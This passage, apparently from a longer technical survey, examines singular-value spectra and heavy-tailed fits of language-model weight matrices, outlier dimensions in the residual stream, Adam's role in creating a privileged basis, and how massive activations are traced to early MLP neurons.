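They also checked whether the outliers were related to the model's inputs. For each singular vector on the input side of a matrix, they found the closest eigenvector of the covariance of the activations entering that matrix. Overlaps were high for singular values outside the bulk and dropped sharply inside it. In one MLP matrix of BERT, where the vectors have 768 entries, the overlaps outside the bulk exceeded 0.5. Overlaps were high below the bulk as well as above it, so counting only large singular values can miss part of what a matrix has learned.

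The attention output matrices are not always this close to random. Staats and colleagues found some overlap for the largest singular values of the layer 15 matrix in Pythia. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the overall size of the attention output and MLP down matrices rises almost linearly with depth, while fewer and fewer directions account for most of it. An average over all layers can therefore hide strong components in the late ones.

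Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, measured the product of the query and key matrices, including the rotary encoding. They counted the effective number of singular directions with

$$r_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

which is 1 if a single direction holds all of the squared size and $K$ if $K$ directions share it equally. The medians were 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.9 for Mistral-7B, 5.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 7.4 for Phi-3-Mini. A head in Llama-3.1-8B has up to 128 such directions, so most of the squared size is in a small fraction of them. However, Shihab and colleagues had selected layers with heavy-tailed spectra and strong leading directions, so other layers are probably less concentrated.

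### Fitting a power law to the tail

Many trained matrices have no clear boundary between a bulk and a few outliers. Their singular values instead thin out gradually. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory on this observation, heavy-tailed self-regularization, according to which training creates correlations throughout a weight matrix, and a heavier tail indicates a better-trained network. The theory describes the tail by a power law in the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values $\lambda = \sigma_k^2$:

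$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. To estimate it, one chooses a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ and assumes that the $k$ eigenvalues above it are independent draws from the power law. The part of their log-likelihood that depends on $\alpha$ is $k\ln(\alpha-1) - \alpha\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, also known as the Hill estimator:

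$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at the median, so the fit uses the largest half of the eigenvalues. It reports an exponent of about 2.85 for Llama-3.1 and almost the same for Tulu-3, which was made by training Llama-3.1 further.

That cutoff has a serious drawback, because half of the eigenvalues will usually include much of the bulk. The estimator also returns an exponent even when there is no tail. If we apply it to the Marchenko–Pastur law, we get about 2.1 for a square matrix and about 3.5 for one four times as long as it is wide. Llama-3.1's exponent lies between these values, so by itself it is not evidence of a power law.

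Shape also complicates comparisons between matrix types. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) reports heavier tails in the query and key matrices of Llama-2-13B than in its MLP matrices, and uses the same cutoff for its exponents. The attention matrices in that model are square and the MLP matrices are not, so part of any difference in exponent would exist before training. Zhang and colleagues observed such a difference at the start of training and attributed it to shape.

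Even with a better cutoff, it is hard to show that a tail follows a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) repeats a warning from 2009 that no test can reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution unless the dataset is exceptionally large. A single head in GPT-2 small has only 64 singular values per matrix. Eigenvalues of a matrix also tend to repel one another, so they are not the independent draws that the estimate assumes.

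### Does the exponent measure quality?

The evidence linking the exponents to model quality is mixed. Zhang and colleagues used the exponents of all the matrices in a model as its profile, and predicted its benchmark scores from the three models with the most similar profiles. In a collection of 499 open models, the average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A competing method based on activations had an error of 3.14 points on MMLU, but did better on two of the other three benchmarks.

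This shows that the profiles contain information about quality, but not that a smaller exponent means a better model. The method may rely largely on which models are related, since the same profiles predicted with 98 percent accuracy which of eight base models a model came from. Zhang and colleagues addressed this possibility by predicting scores within two families of related models. The predicted rankings correlated significantly with the true ones in seven of eight cases.

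He and colleagues brought the exponents closer together during training by applying less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to matrices with heavier tails. In their billion-parameter model, the best perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 14.66 to 14.55. This small gain supports balancing the exponents rather than making them all as small as possible. He and colleagues associate a low exponent in an individual layer with overtraining, while Zhang and colleagues associate it with undertraining.

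In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) tracked the spectra of OLMo 2 models through training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a power-law tail had begun to form after 20 billion tokens. By 100 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had separate outliers and several narrow peaks, and neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law described them well. The spectra of the MLP matrices stayed closer to a power law, but the fit worsened as the models improved. Good models may develop a power-law tail at some stage of training, but in these models the tail did not track the later improvement.

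### Where the tail could come from

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) note that trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra even though their entries are not heavy-tailed. They therefore reject the simplest explanation for these spectra, which is that a matrix with enough extreme entries has extreme singular values.

A component can be strong without any large entries if it is spread over the whole matrix. Suppose we add a component of strength $288\sigma$, three times the upper edge, to a random matrix of the same shape as Llama's key matrix. If it is spread evenly, each entry changes by $288\sigma/\sqrt{4096\times1024}$, or about $0.14\sigma$. A histogram of the entries would hardly change, but the component's singular value would be far outside the bulk. Shuffling the entries is a good check, because it keeps the histogram but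 destroys the component. If the large singular values disappear after shuffling, they came from how the entries were arranged.

Hodgkinson and colleagues make the same objection to a second explanation, the Kesten mechanism, in which repeated random multiplication during training occasionally produces very large values. In the forms studied so far, this mechanism makes the entries heavy-tailed too.

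A third explanation is that the tail comes from the data. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to a power of $1/k$. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) models the covariance of a language model's input as $\sum_k p_k v_k v_k^\top$, where $p_k$ is the frequency of token $k$ and $v_k$ its vector. If the vectors were orthogonal and had length one, the eigenvalues would equal the frequencies and follow the same power law. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so this can hold only approximately. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that data matters but doubt that it fully explains the tail, because different architectures trained on the same data do not have similar exponents.

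Their own model adds the structure of the network. In an ordinary random matrix, the eigenvalues repel one another strongly, which keeps the spectrum compact. In their model, a parameter $\kappa$ sets the strength of this repulsion. More structure means a lower $\kappa$ and a heavier tail, even without heavy-tailed entries. For trained weights, the model predicts a power law that an exponential factor eventually cuts off. This fits the facts better than the first two explanations, but it rests on an assumed form for the probability of a trained matrix. The model shows how structure could produce a heavy tail, but not how much of the tail in a given language model arises this way.

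Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, instead describe how singular values move during training. The gradient pushes each one up or down, random noise from small batches of data shakes it, and nearby values repel. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \ge n$, their equation for the $k$-th singular value is equivalent to

$$d\sigma_k = \eta\,(D R_k - g_k)\,dt + \sqrt{2\eta D}\;dB_k$$

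$$R_k = \frac12\left[\frac{m-n+1}{\sigma_k} + \sum_{j\neq k}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_k-\sigma_j}+\frac{1}{\sigma_k+\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\sigma_k$, $D$ the strength of the noise and $dB_k$ a random kick. The repulsion comes from the terms $1/(\sigma_k-\sigma_j)$, which grow as two singular values approach each other.

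In an image classifier, this equation's predictions followed the eight largest singular values well for about 300 batches before drifting from the true values. The theory is less accurate in the tail. Its long-run distribution contains the factor $e^{-c\sigma^2}$, which falls faster than any power law, and it predicted far fewer large values than the researchers observed. They suspect the error comes from their assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction. They also trained with SGD, so it is unclear how far the equation applies to models trained with Adam.

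### A heavy tail has no gap

To subtract the shared component from a matrix, we have to decide how many singular components to remove. A power-law spectrum has no clear gap to guide this choice, so any cutoff separates two components of nearly equal strength. With an exponent of $\alpha$, the $k$-th singular value is roughly proportional to $k^{-1/(2(\alpha-1))}$. For $\alpha=2.85$, the first is 1.21 times the second, the tenth is 1.03 times the eleventh, and the hundredth is 1.003 times the next.

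Using the upper edge of the bulk as a cutoff does not solve the problem either. Modules can also stand out from noise, as the stronger group modes did in the worked example, so removing everything above the edge would remove those modules along with the shared component.

Individual attention heads may be easier, since Borodin and colleagues found separate outliers in some of them. But a gap in one head's spectrum doesn't show how many components the heads share. In a heavy-tailed matrix, the analyst chooses how many components to subtract, and a block pattern that appears for only one choice is weak evidence of modules.

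### Testing whether a component is shared

A component with a large singular value is not necessarily shared. In the worked example, the component of strength $288\sigma$ changed every entry of the matrix slightly, so it connected all the rows and columns. Changing a single entry by $288\sigma$ would add a component of the same strength, but it would connect only one row and one column.

The difference shows in the singular vectors. For a vector $v$ of length one, with one entry per unit, the participation ratio is

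$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

It ranges from 1, when only one unit has a nonzero entry, to $N$, when all $N$ units have entries of equal size. Shihab and colleagues' $r_2$ applies the same formula to singular values. It counts the directions that a matrix uses, so a low $r_2$ does not show whether many units share those directions.

Take the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. If a direction involves all of them equally, each entry is $1/12$, and

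$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{144\times(1/12)^4} = 144$$

Now suppose one head has an entry of 0.9 and the other 143 entries are equal, at about 0.036 each. The fourth powers add up to 0.6561 + 0.0003, so the participation ratio is 1.5. This component belongs almost entirely to one head, however large its singular value.

| Vector over 144 heads | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| All entries equal | 144 |
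| Half the entries $+1/12$, half $-1/12$ | 144 |
| 72 equal entries, the rest zero | 72 |
| Random direction | about 49 |
| One entry of 0.9, the rest equal | 1.5 |

A random direction scores about $N/3$, so a value near 49 would not mean that the component is confined to a third of the heads. A more important limitation, shown in the second row, is that the ratio ignores signs, so it gives the contrast between two modules the same score as a component shared by all units. We therefore also need to check the signs. In the two-group table, the shared mode had the same sign everywhere and the group mode did not. In a weight matrix, the sign of a single unit's entry can be arbitrary, so this check is more reliable on a table of coupling strengths.

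The formula also requires each entry of the singular vector to correspond to a unit. In an MLP layer's input matrix, one side of each singular vector has an entry for every neuron, so the formula applies directly. The other side has an entry for every coordinate of the residual stream, and a low ratio there points to outlier dimensions, not to a small group of units. For attention heads, one sums the squared entries within each head to get shares $p_h$, then computes $1/\sum_h p_h^2$. Rotating a head's internal coordinates does not change these shares.

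## Finding outlier dimensions in the residual stream

When a singular vector of a weight matrix is concentrated in a few residual stream coordinates, those coordinates are probably outlier dimensions. Researchers have defined these in several ways, partly because they had different aims. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) searches BERT and similar models for weights that the models need to perform well. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examines which coordinates make two tokens look alike. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) is about storing a model's numbers in 8 bits, which works badly when a few of them are huge. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) studies models fine-tuned on classification tasks.

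| Criterion | What one measures | Which coordinates count |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (Kovaleva) | The learned gain and bias that each layer's final normalization applies to the coordinate | Both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half the layers |
| Similarity (Timkey) | The coordinate's share of the average cosine similarity between random tokens | Those with the largest shares; no fixed cutoff |
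| Magnitude (Dettmers) | The absolute value of the activation | At least 6, in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions |
| Variance (Rudman) | The variance across inputs | At least 5 times the average over all coordinates |

The cutoffs are practical choices. Kovaleva and colleagues lowered theirs to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to 2 standard deviations for RoBERTa. *LLM.int8()* uses a cutoff of 6 because storing larger values separately stopped compression from hurting the model. Its other two cutoffs leave exactly one outlier dimension in the smallest model.

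### Four criteria, four different answers

Suppose a residual stream has 768 coordinates, and 763 of them have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across tokens. We made up the other five as examples. Each has normally distributed values, with the same distribution in every layer. Bold marks the coordinates that each criterion selects.

| Coordinate | Mean | Standard deviation | Gain and bias both extreme | Share of similarity | Positions with size 6 or more | Variance relative to average |
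|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 | no | **80%** | **100%** | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | no | 0% | 5% | **8.6** |
| C | 0.5 | 1.2 | **yes** | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| D | 10 | 4 | **yes** | **20%** | **84%** | **15.3** |
| E | 0 | 4 | no | 0% | **13%** | **15.3** |

No two criteria select the same set of coordinates, and only D meets all four. A has very large activations but almost no variance. B and E vary a lot around zero, so their contributions to similarity cancel out on average. C has ordinary activations, and its gain and bias are unusual only because those of the other coordinates are so close together.

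The criteria also give very different counts in real models. Kovaleva and colleagues found two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381. Rudman and colleagues counted 62 in BERT, although they pooled several tasks and training runs. They credit their variance rule partly to Kovaleva and colleagues, whose rule uses parameters instead. Papers that seem to share a definition may therefore use different ones.

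Counting outliers that don't recur also gives a much larger total. In their 2023 work on rotating the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues counted every coordinate that ever exceeded 6 and found 20 to 60 among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. *LLM.int8()* applied all three conditions and found at most seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

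Another weakness of a fixed cutoff of 6 is that it depends on the scale of the stream. If a model normalizes the stream before each layer reads it, we could multiply the embeddings and everything the layers write by ten without changing the model's behavior, because the normalization would cancel the change. But many more raw coordinates would exceed 6. The other three criteria are relative, so they avoid this problem.

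Recurrence across layers matters most for finding a component that units throughout the model share. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* looks only at the last layer, and counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median size is in the top 1 percent of all activations there. By this test, Pythia-12B has 36 and OPT-13B has four. Most of the last-layer outliers in the models the paper covers were not outliers in earlier layers, so they could connect only units near the end of the model.

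### When one coordinate decides which tokens look alike

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between two tokens, averaged over 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 coordinates each. In the later layers, one to five coordinates contributed most of the similarity, whereas equal contributions would be about 0.13 percent each. XLNet was the most extreme case. One coordinate in its final layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

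A coordinate can have a large average share without determining which tokens look alike. Coordinate A in our table adds nearly the same amount to every pair, so it raises all the similarities but barely changes their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain.

| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share of top coordinate | Variation explained without the top one | Without the top three |
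|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 12% | 15% |

Removing a single coordinate in BERT and XLNet, or three in GPT-2, almost completely changed which tokens had similar representations. These coordinates often had special values for full stops or for the first token, so similarity scores in the affected layers partly measured punctuation and position.

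To correct for this, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They tested this on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. Standardizing brought the models' similarities closer to the ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. The later layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly because a few coordinates hid the information, but after standardizing they did about as well as the middle layers.

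Two alternatives were less reliable. Subtracting only the mean did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also had very high variance. Subtracting the mean and the top few principal components (the directions of greatest variance) generally worked, but it failed in GPT-2's final layer no matter how many components were removed. Subtracting the largest component may therefore fail to reveal modules.

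Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the models relied on these coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They concluded that model behavior did not rely on these coordinates, although they noted that zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate.

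This 2021 conclusion has not held up as a general rule. Kovaleva and colleagues reported the same year that disabling the outlier dimensions in every layer badly damaged BERT, and later papers found similar damage in larger models. The results may be compatible, since Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling these dimensions in the last layer alone did little harm.

Rudman and colleagues challenged the conclusion in another way. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to classify each sentence solely by whether its value on the highest-variance outlier dimension was above or below a threshold. With GPT-2, average accuracy fell only from 81.9 percent for the full model to 79.7 percent, but with BERT it fell from 83.6 to 69.4 percent. Results also varied by task. Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on one task but dropped from 71.9 to 47.7 percent on another,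 which is no better than guessing.

An outlier dimension can contain nearly all the information a task requires, at least after the model is trained on that task. Rudman and colleagues suggest that the dimension's value drives the model's decisions, but their test shows only that the information is available there. The full model might get the same information from other dimensions. In BERT, for example, the fifth-largest outlier dimension did almost as well as the full model on a task where the largest did badly.

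### Why any coordinate is special

Rotating the residual stream, together with the matrices that use it, leaves the model's output unchanged. If training ignored the choice of coordinates, a strong direction would usually be spread over all of them, with about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length on each. To test for this without choosing a cutoff, Elhage and colleagues used the kurtosis of a token's vector:

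$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates. A randomly oriented vector has a kurtosis of about 3, and a vector with a single non-zero coordinate has one close to $d$. When $\mu$ is zero, the kurtosis is $d$ divided by the participation ratio, so the value of 3 corresponds to the ratio of $N/3$ for random directions in the previous section. A typical token in our invented table would score about 80, mostly because of A.

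In Elhage and colleagues' model, the activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. The researchers then tested the possible causes one at a time.

Layer normalization was a possible cause of the outliers because it applies a separate gain to each coordinate. Replacing it with a version that has one gain for the whole vector and does not subtract the mean left the outliers at least as strong as before. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports the same result for a GPT-2 model, and also reports outliers in models without bias terms.

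Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and keeping large and small values in separate coordinates might avoid this. But rotating the trained model had barely changed its loss, so rounding could matter only by affecting the gradients during training.

This is why they also trained one model with a different rotation at every read and write, and another with the same rotation in every layer. Both learned normally, and the stream's kurtosis was close to 3 in both. But the model with the shared rotation had outliers just as strong as before when they viewed its stream in the coordinates that its layers used. The model with separate rotations had only weak traces of them, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore seem to need many layers that work in the same coordinates, which would mean that the model's units produce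 them together.

That left Adam as the main suspect. It changes each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) leads to a step with equal parts in both coordinates. If we first rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam follows the gradient exactly. Plain gradient descent takes the same step either way. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that Adam respects only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, whereas gradient descent respects all rotations.

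Singh also trained transformers that initially computed the same function but had different rotations inside their attention heads. Gradient descent kept them identical up to rounding error. With Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their $W_{QK}$ matrices differed by 56 percent. The experiment confirms that Adam depends on the coordinates, but it did not involve the residual stream or its outliers.

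*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* gives more direct evidence. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimizers. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. They trained the second model for about 16 times as many steps so that it reached the same loss, so the difference was not due to a worse model.

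*From Attention to Activation* found the same pattern in a 130-million-parameter model, with a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. The model trained with gradient descent made worse predictions, but a version of Adam that works in randomly rotated coordinates also removed most of the outliers without making predictions worse. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) likewise reports that, regardless of batch size, outliers depended on whether the optimizer scaled each weight separately or worked in rotated coordinates.

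Together, these experiments make a strong case that Adam's separate scaling of each weight causes outlier dimensions, at least in fairly small models. They don't explain how. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on an identity for $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each, collected in a matrix $X$ whose squared entries average one:

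$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

Here the kurtosis measures how uneven the coordinates are in overall size. When the inputs resemble one another, the right side is large, so either some coordinates must be much larger than others or different coordinates must be correlated. The proposed explanation is that Adam is bad at producing these correlations, so the coordinates become uneven instead.

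The identity is exact, but the claim about Adam is less certain, and the paper's experiments are on image compression. The claim does fit a result in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features*, where rotated optimizers produced more similar inputs yet lower kurtosis than the ordinary versions.

Adam may benefit from the ordinary coordinates in other ways. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, 2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream and saw no such decline, so the benefit probably does not come from outliers in the stream.

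Adam treats all axes alike, so chance should determine which coordinate becomes an outlier. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base had outliers in different positions and with opposite signs. An outlier's index, such as 308, therefore applies only to the copy in which it was found.

### From coordinates to a hub in the weights

A matrix that writes to the residual stream has one row per dimension of the stream, and a matrix that reads from it has one column per dimension. If many units write strongly to an outlier dimension and many others read strongly from it, the dimension connects them all.

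There is good evidence that outlier dimensions show up in the weights that write to the residual stream. In the models in *From Attention to Activation*, the largest weights acted on the outlier coordinates, such as the matching rows of the attention and MLP output matrices. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* gives evidence that the strongest directions of the last MLP output matrix increase the last-layer outliers, which would link outlier dimensions to large singular values.

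The same coordinate may not stand out in every matrix. Kovaleva and colleagues listed the seven parts of BERT-base where they found unusual coordinates. Dimension 308 appears in all seven, but only one of them, the MLP output, is a weight matrix. The other six are biases or normalization parameters.

The reading side matters just as much. Suppose an outlier dimension holds a share $p$ of a reader's squared weight and a share $q$ of a writer's, and their other weights are randomly oriented. The coupling coefficient from the first section then averages

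$$C^2 \approx pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{d-1}$$

If both shares are 5 percent and $d$ is 768, $C^2$ is about 0.0037, or 2.8 times the chance level of 1/768. In each unit, the row or column for that dimension would be about six times as long as a typical one. If the writers' share is high but the readers' share is the ordinary 1/768, $C^2$ is exactly at chance. A dimension can therefore have very large activations without being a hub in a graph built from weights.

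A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a shared direction. Rotating the stream would leave every $C$ the same but spread an outlier dimension over all the coordinates, so all four criteria might miss it. For example, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with one common rotation, and its stream looked ordinary until they rotated it back. The experiments with Adam explain why a strong direction lines up with a coordinate, but they don't show whether a model trained another way would have an equally strong direction that doesn't line up with one.

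### Folding in the normalization gains

Before we can measure how strongly a unit reads a coordinate, we have to account for the normalization in between. In most recent models, a layer reads a normalized copy of the stream. If $\hat x$ is the stream after centering and division by its size, $\gamma$ the gains and $\beta$ the biases, a reader with matrix $R$ computes

$$R(\gamma\odot\hat x + \beta) = R\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\hat x + R\beta$$

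The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Folding multiplies each column of $R$ by its gain, giving $R\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, and adds $R\beta$ to the reader's bias, without changing the model's output.

Unless we fold the gains into the weights, the size of a column is arbitrary. As *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes, we can multiply a coordinate's gain by any positive number and divide the matching weights by the same number without changing what the model computes. Suppose a neuron reads four coordinates with equal weights, so that each holds 25 percent of its squared weight. If the first coordinate has a gain of 4 and the others a gain of 1, the first coordinate's share after folding is 16/19, or 84 percent. With a gain of 0.25 instead, its share is 2 percent. The raw weights are the same in both cases, but the coordinate could be a hub only in the first.

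LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates. To include this, we subtract each row's mean from that row of the folded matrix. This is safe, unlike subtracting the mean of all the entries, because it removes only what LayerNorm discards anyway. We can't fold in the division by the vector's size, because the size varies by token, but this division scales every reader at that position equally.

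BERT needs different treatment because it normalizes the residual stream after each addition. The normalization gains scale both the next layer's input and the stream passed on to later layers, so folding them into only the next matrix would change what the model computes.

After folding the gains into the weights, we can calculate the share of each unit's squared reading and writing weights that falls on a suspected outlier dimension. We then compute the participation ratio of these shares across units, separately for readers and writers, to see whether most units use the dimension or only a few do.

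## Tracing massive activations to particular weights

A massive activation appears at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can trace the activation by measuring how much each part of the network adds to the extreme coordinates at those tokens. In the models examined so far, most of the value comes from one or two early MLP layers, and sometimes from a single neuron.

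### Early layers write it and late layers cancel it

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed the largest coordinates of the stream through several Llama and Qwen models. They counted each layer's attention and MLP as separate steps, so a model with 32 layers has 64 steps, where odd steps are attention and even steps are MLPs.

| Model | Steps | Written at | Cancelled at |
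|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (MLP of layer 2) | 62 (MLP of layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (MLP of layer 7) | 70 and 72 (MLPs of layers 35 and 36) |

In between, the other steps typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the extreme values stay almost unchanged. The late MLPs then add values of about the same size but opposite sign.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar early origin in six models. The second layer's MLP wrote the massive activation in four of them, including Llama 2 7B. Even in QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers, the fifth layer's MLP wrote it.

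### How an MLP layer can amplify one direction

The MLPs in these models are gated, so each neuron has two read vectors instead of one. If $h$ is the normalized input, neuron $i$ adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top h)\,(u_i^\top h)\,w_i$$

to the stream, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are its read vectors and $w_i$ is its write vector. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative.

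Sun and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes the gate values of tokens with massive activations very little. If we replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$, the layer's output at coordinate $k$ becomes

$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

where $w_{ki}$ is the $k$-th entry of $w_i$. Only the symmetric part of $U_k$ affects the result, so we can use $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ instead. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ and eigenvectors $s_r$ (of length one) split the output into squares:

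$$y_k \approx \sum_r \lambda_r\,(s_r^\top h)^2$$

For ordinary coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates with massive activations, Sun and colleagues found one eigenvalue, $\lambda_\star$, far larger than the rest. Its term is then nearly the whole sum. RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ once we fold its gains into the read vectors, so the projection $s_\star^\top h$ equals $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Squaring it gives

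$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta$$

The paper prints this last line as $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the square. In Llama 2 7B, where $d$ is 4,096, the squared cosine between $s_\star$ and a randomly oriented input averages 1/4,096, so with the square included the output averages $\lambda_\star$. A perfectly aligned input produces 4,096 times as much, and even a cosine of 0.5 produces 1,024 times as much.

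The extreme coordinates also have nearly the same $s_\star$, so an input that points along that direction triggers all of them at once, with values proportional to their eigenvalues. This explains why the ratios between massive activations stay nearly fixed from one token to the next.

A single neuron could produce this pattern. Suppose its two read vectors are parallel, both pointing along $s$. Its contribution to $S_k$ is then

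$$w_k\,\|g\|\,\|u\|\;s s^\top$$

which has the same eigenvector for every coordinate $k$ and an eigenvalue proportional to $w_k$. The extreme coordinates are simply the large entries of the neuron's write vector. If the read vectors were at right angles instead, the contribution would have two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, so neither would dominate. The weights fit the parallel case. Sun and colleagues found unusually large output weights from certain neurons to the extreme coordinates, and the read vectors of those neurons were nearly parallel.

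Massive activations do not require gated MLPs. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs, the largest activation was 3,818 with gated MLPs and 3,369 with ordinary ones. It was still 637 in a model with only attention layers, where it built up over several layers. Such a model may have no single unit to trace the activation to.

### Why the first token triggers it

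Sun and colleagues found that, in each of seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary items they tested produced massive activations at the start of a text but rarely did so later. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of one. Each attention layer therefore applies a fixed linear map to the token's normalized vector, whatever text follows. In the trained models, these maps turn almost any first token towards $s_\star$.

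Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop massive activations in a similar way, because several early heads attend mostly to the token itself. Most of the exceptions at the first position were characters from rare scripts, whose embeddings had changed little since initialization.

The normalization gains can also contribute to massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In this model, the massive activation appears at layer 7. Before that layer's MLP, the first token's vector was concentrated on coordinates with large gains, and its normalized vector was much longer than those of other tokens. In the quadratic approximation, doubling the length of the MLP's input quadruples its output.

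### One coordinate or one direction?

Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU barely changes its input. They compared the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU, using cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths. Both should be close to 1 if the assumption holds.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
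| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that only Llama 2 7B approximately passes. DeepSeek-R1-8B is not far behind, but the assumption clearly fails in the last two models.

This test covers all the neurons in the layer, but a massive activation may depend on only a few. SiLU could still be close to the identity for those few. For example, it maps a gate value of 5 to 4.97. The failed test therefore rules out the quadratic form as a description of the whole layer, but not as a description of those few neurons.

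Mao and colleagues' own explanation is also quadratic. They let a single input coordinate $c$ grow to a large positive value $x$ and hold the others fixed. The output then approaches

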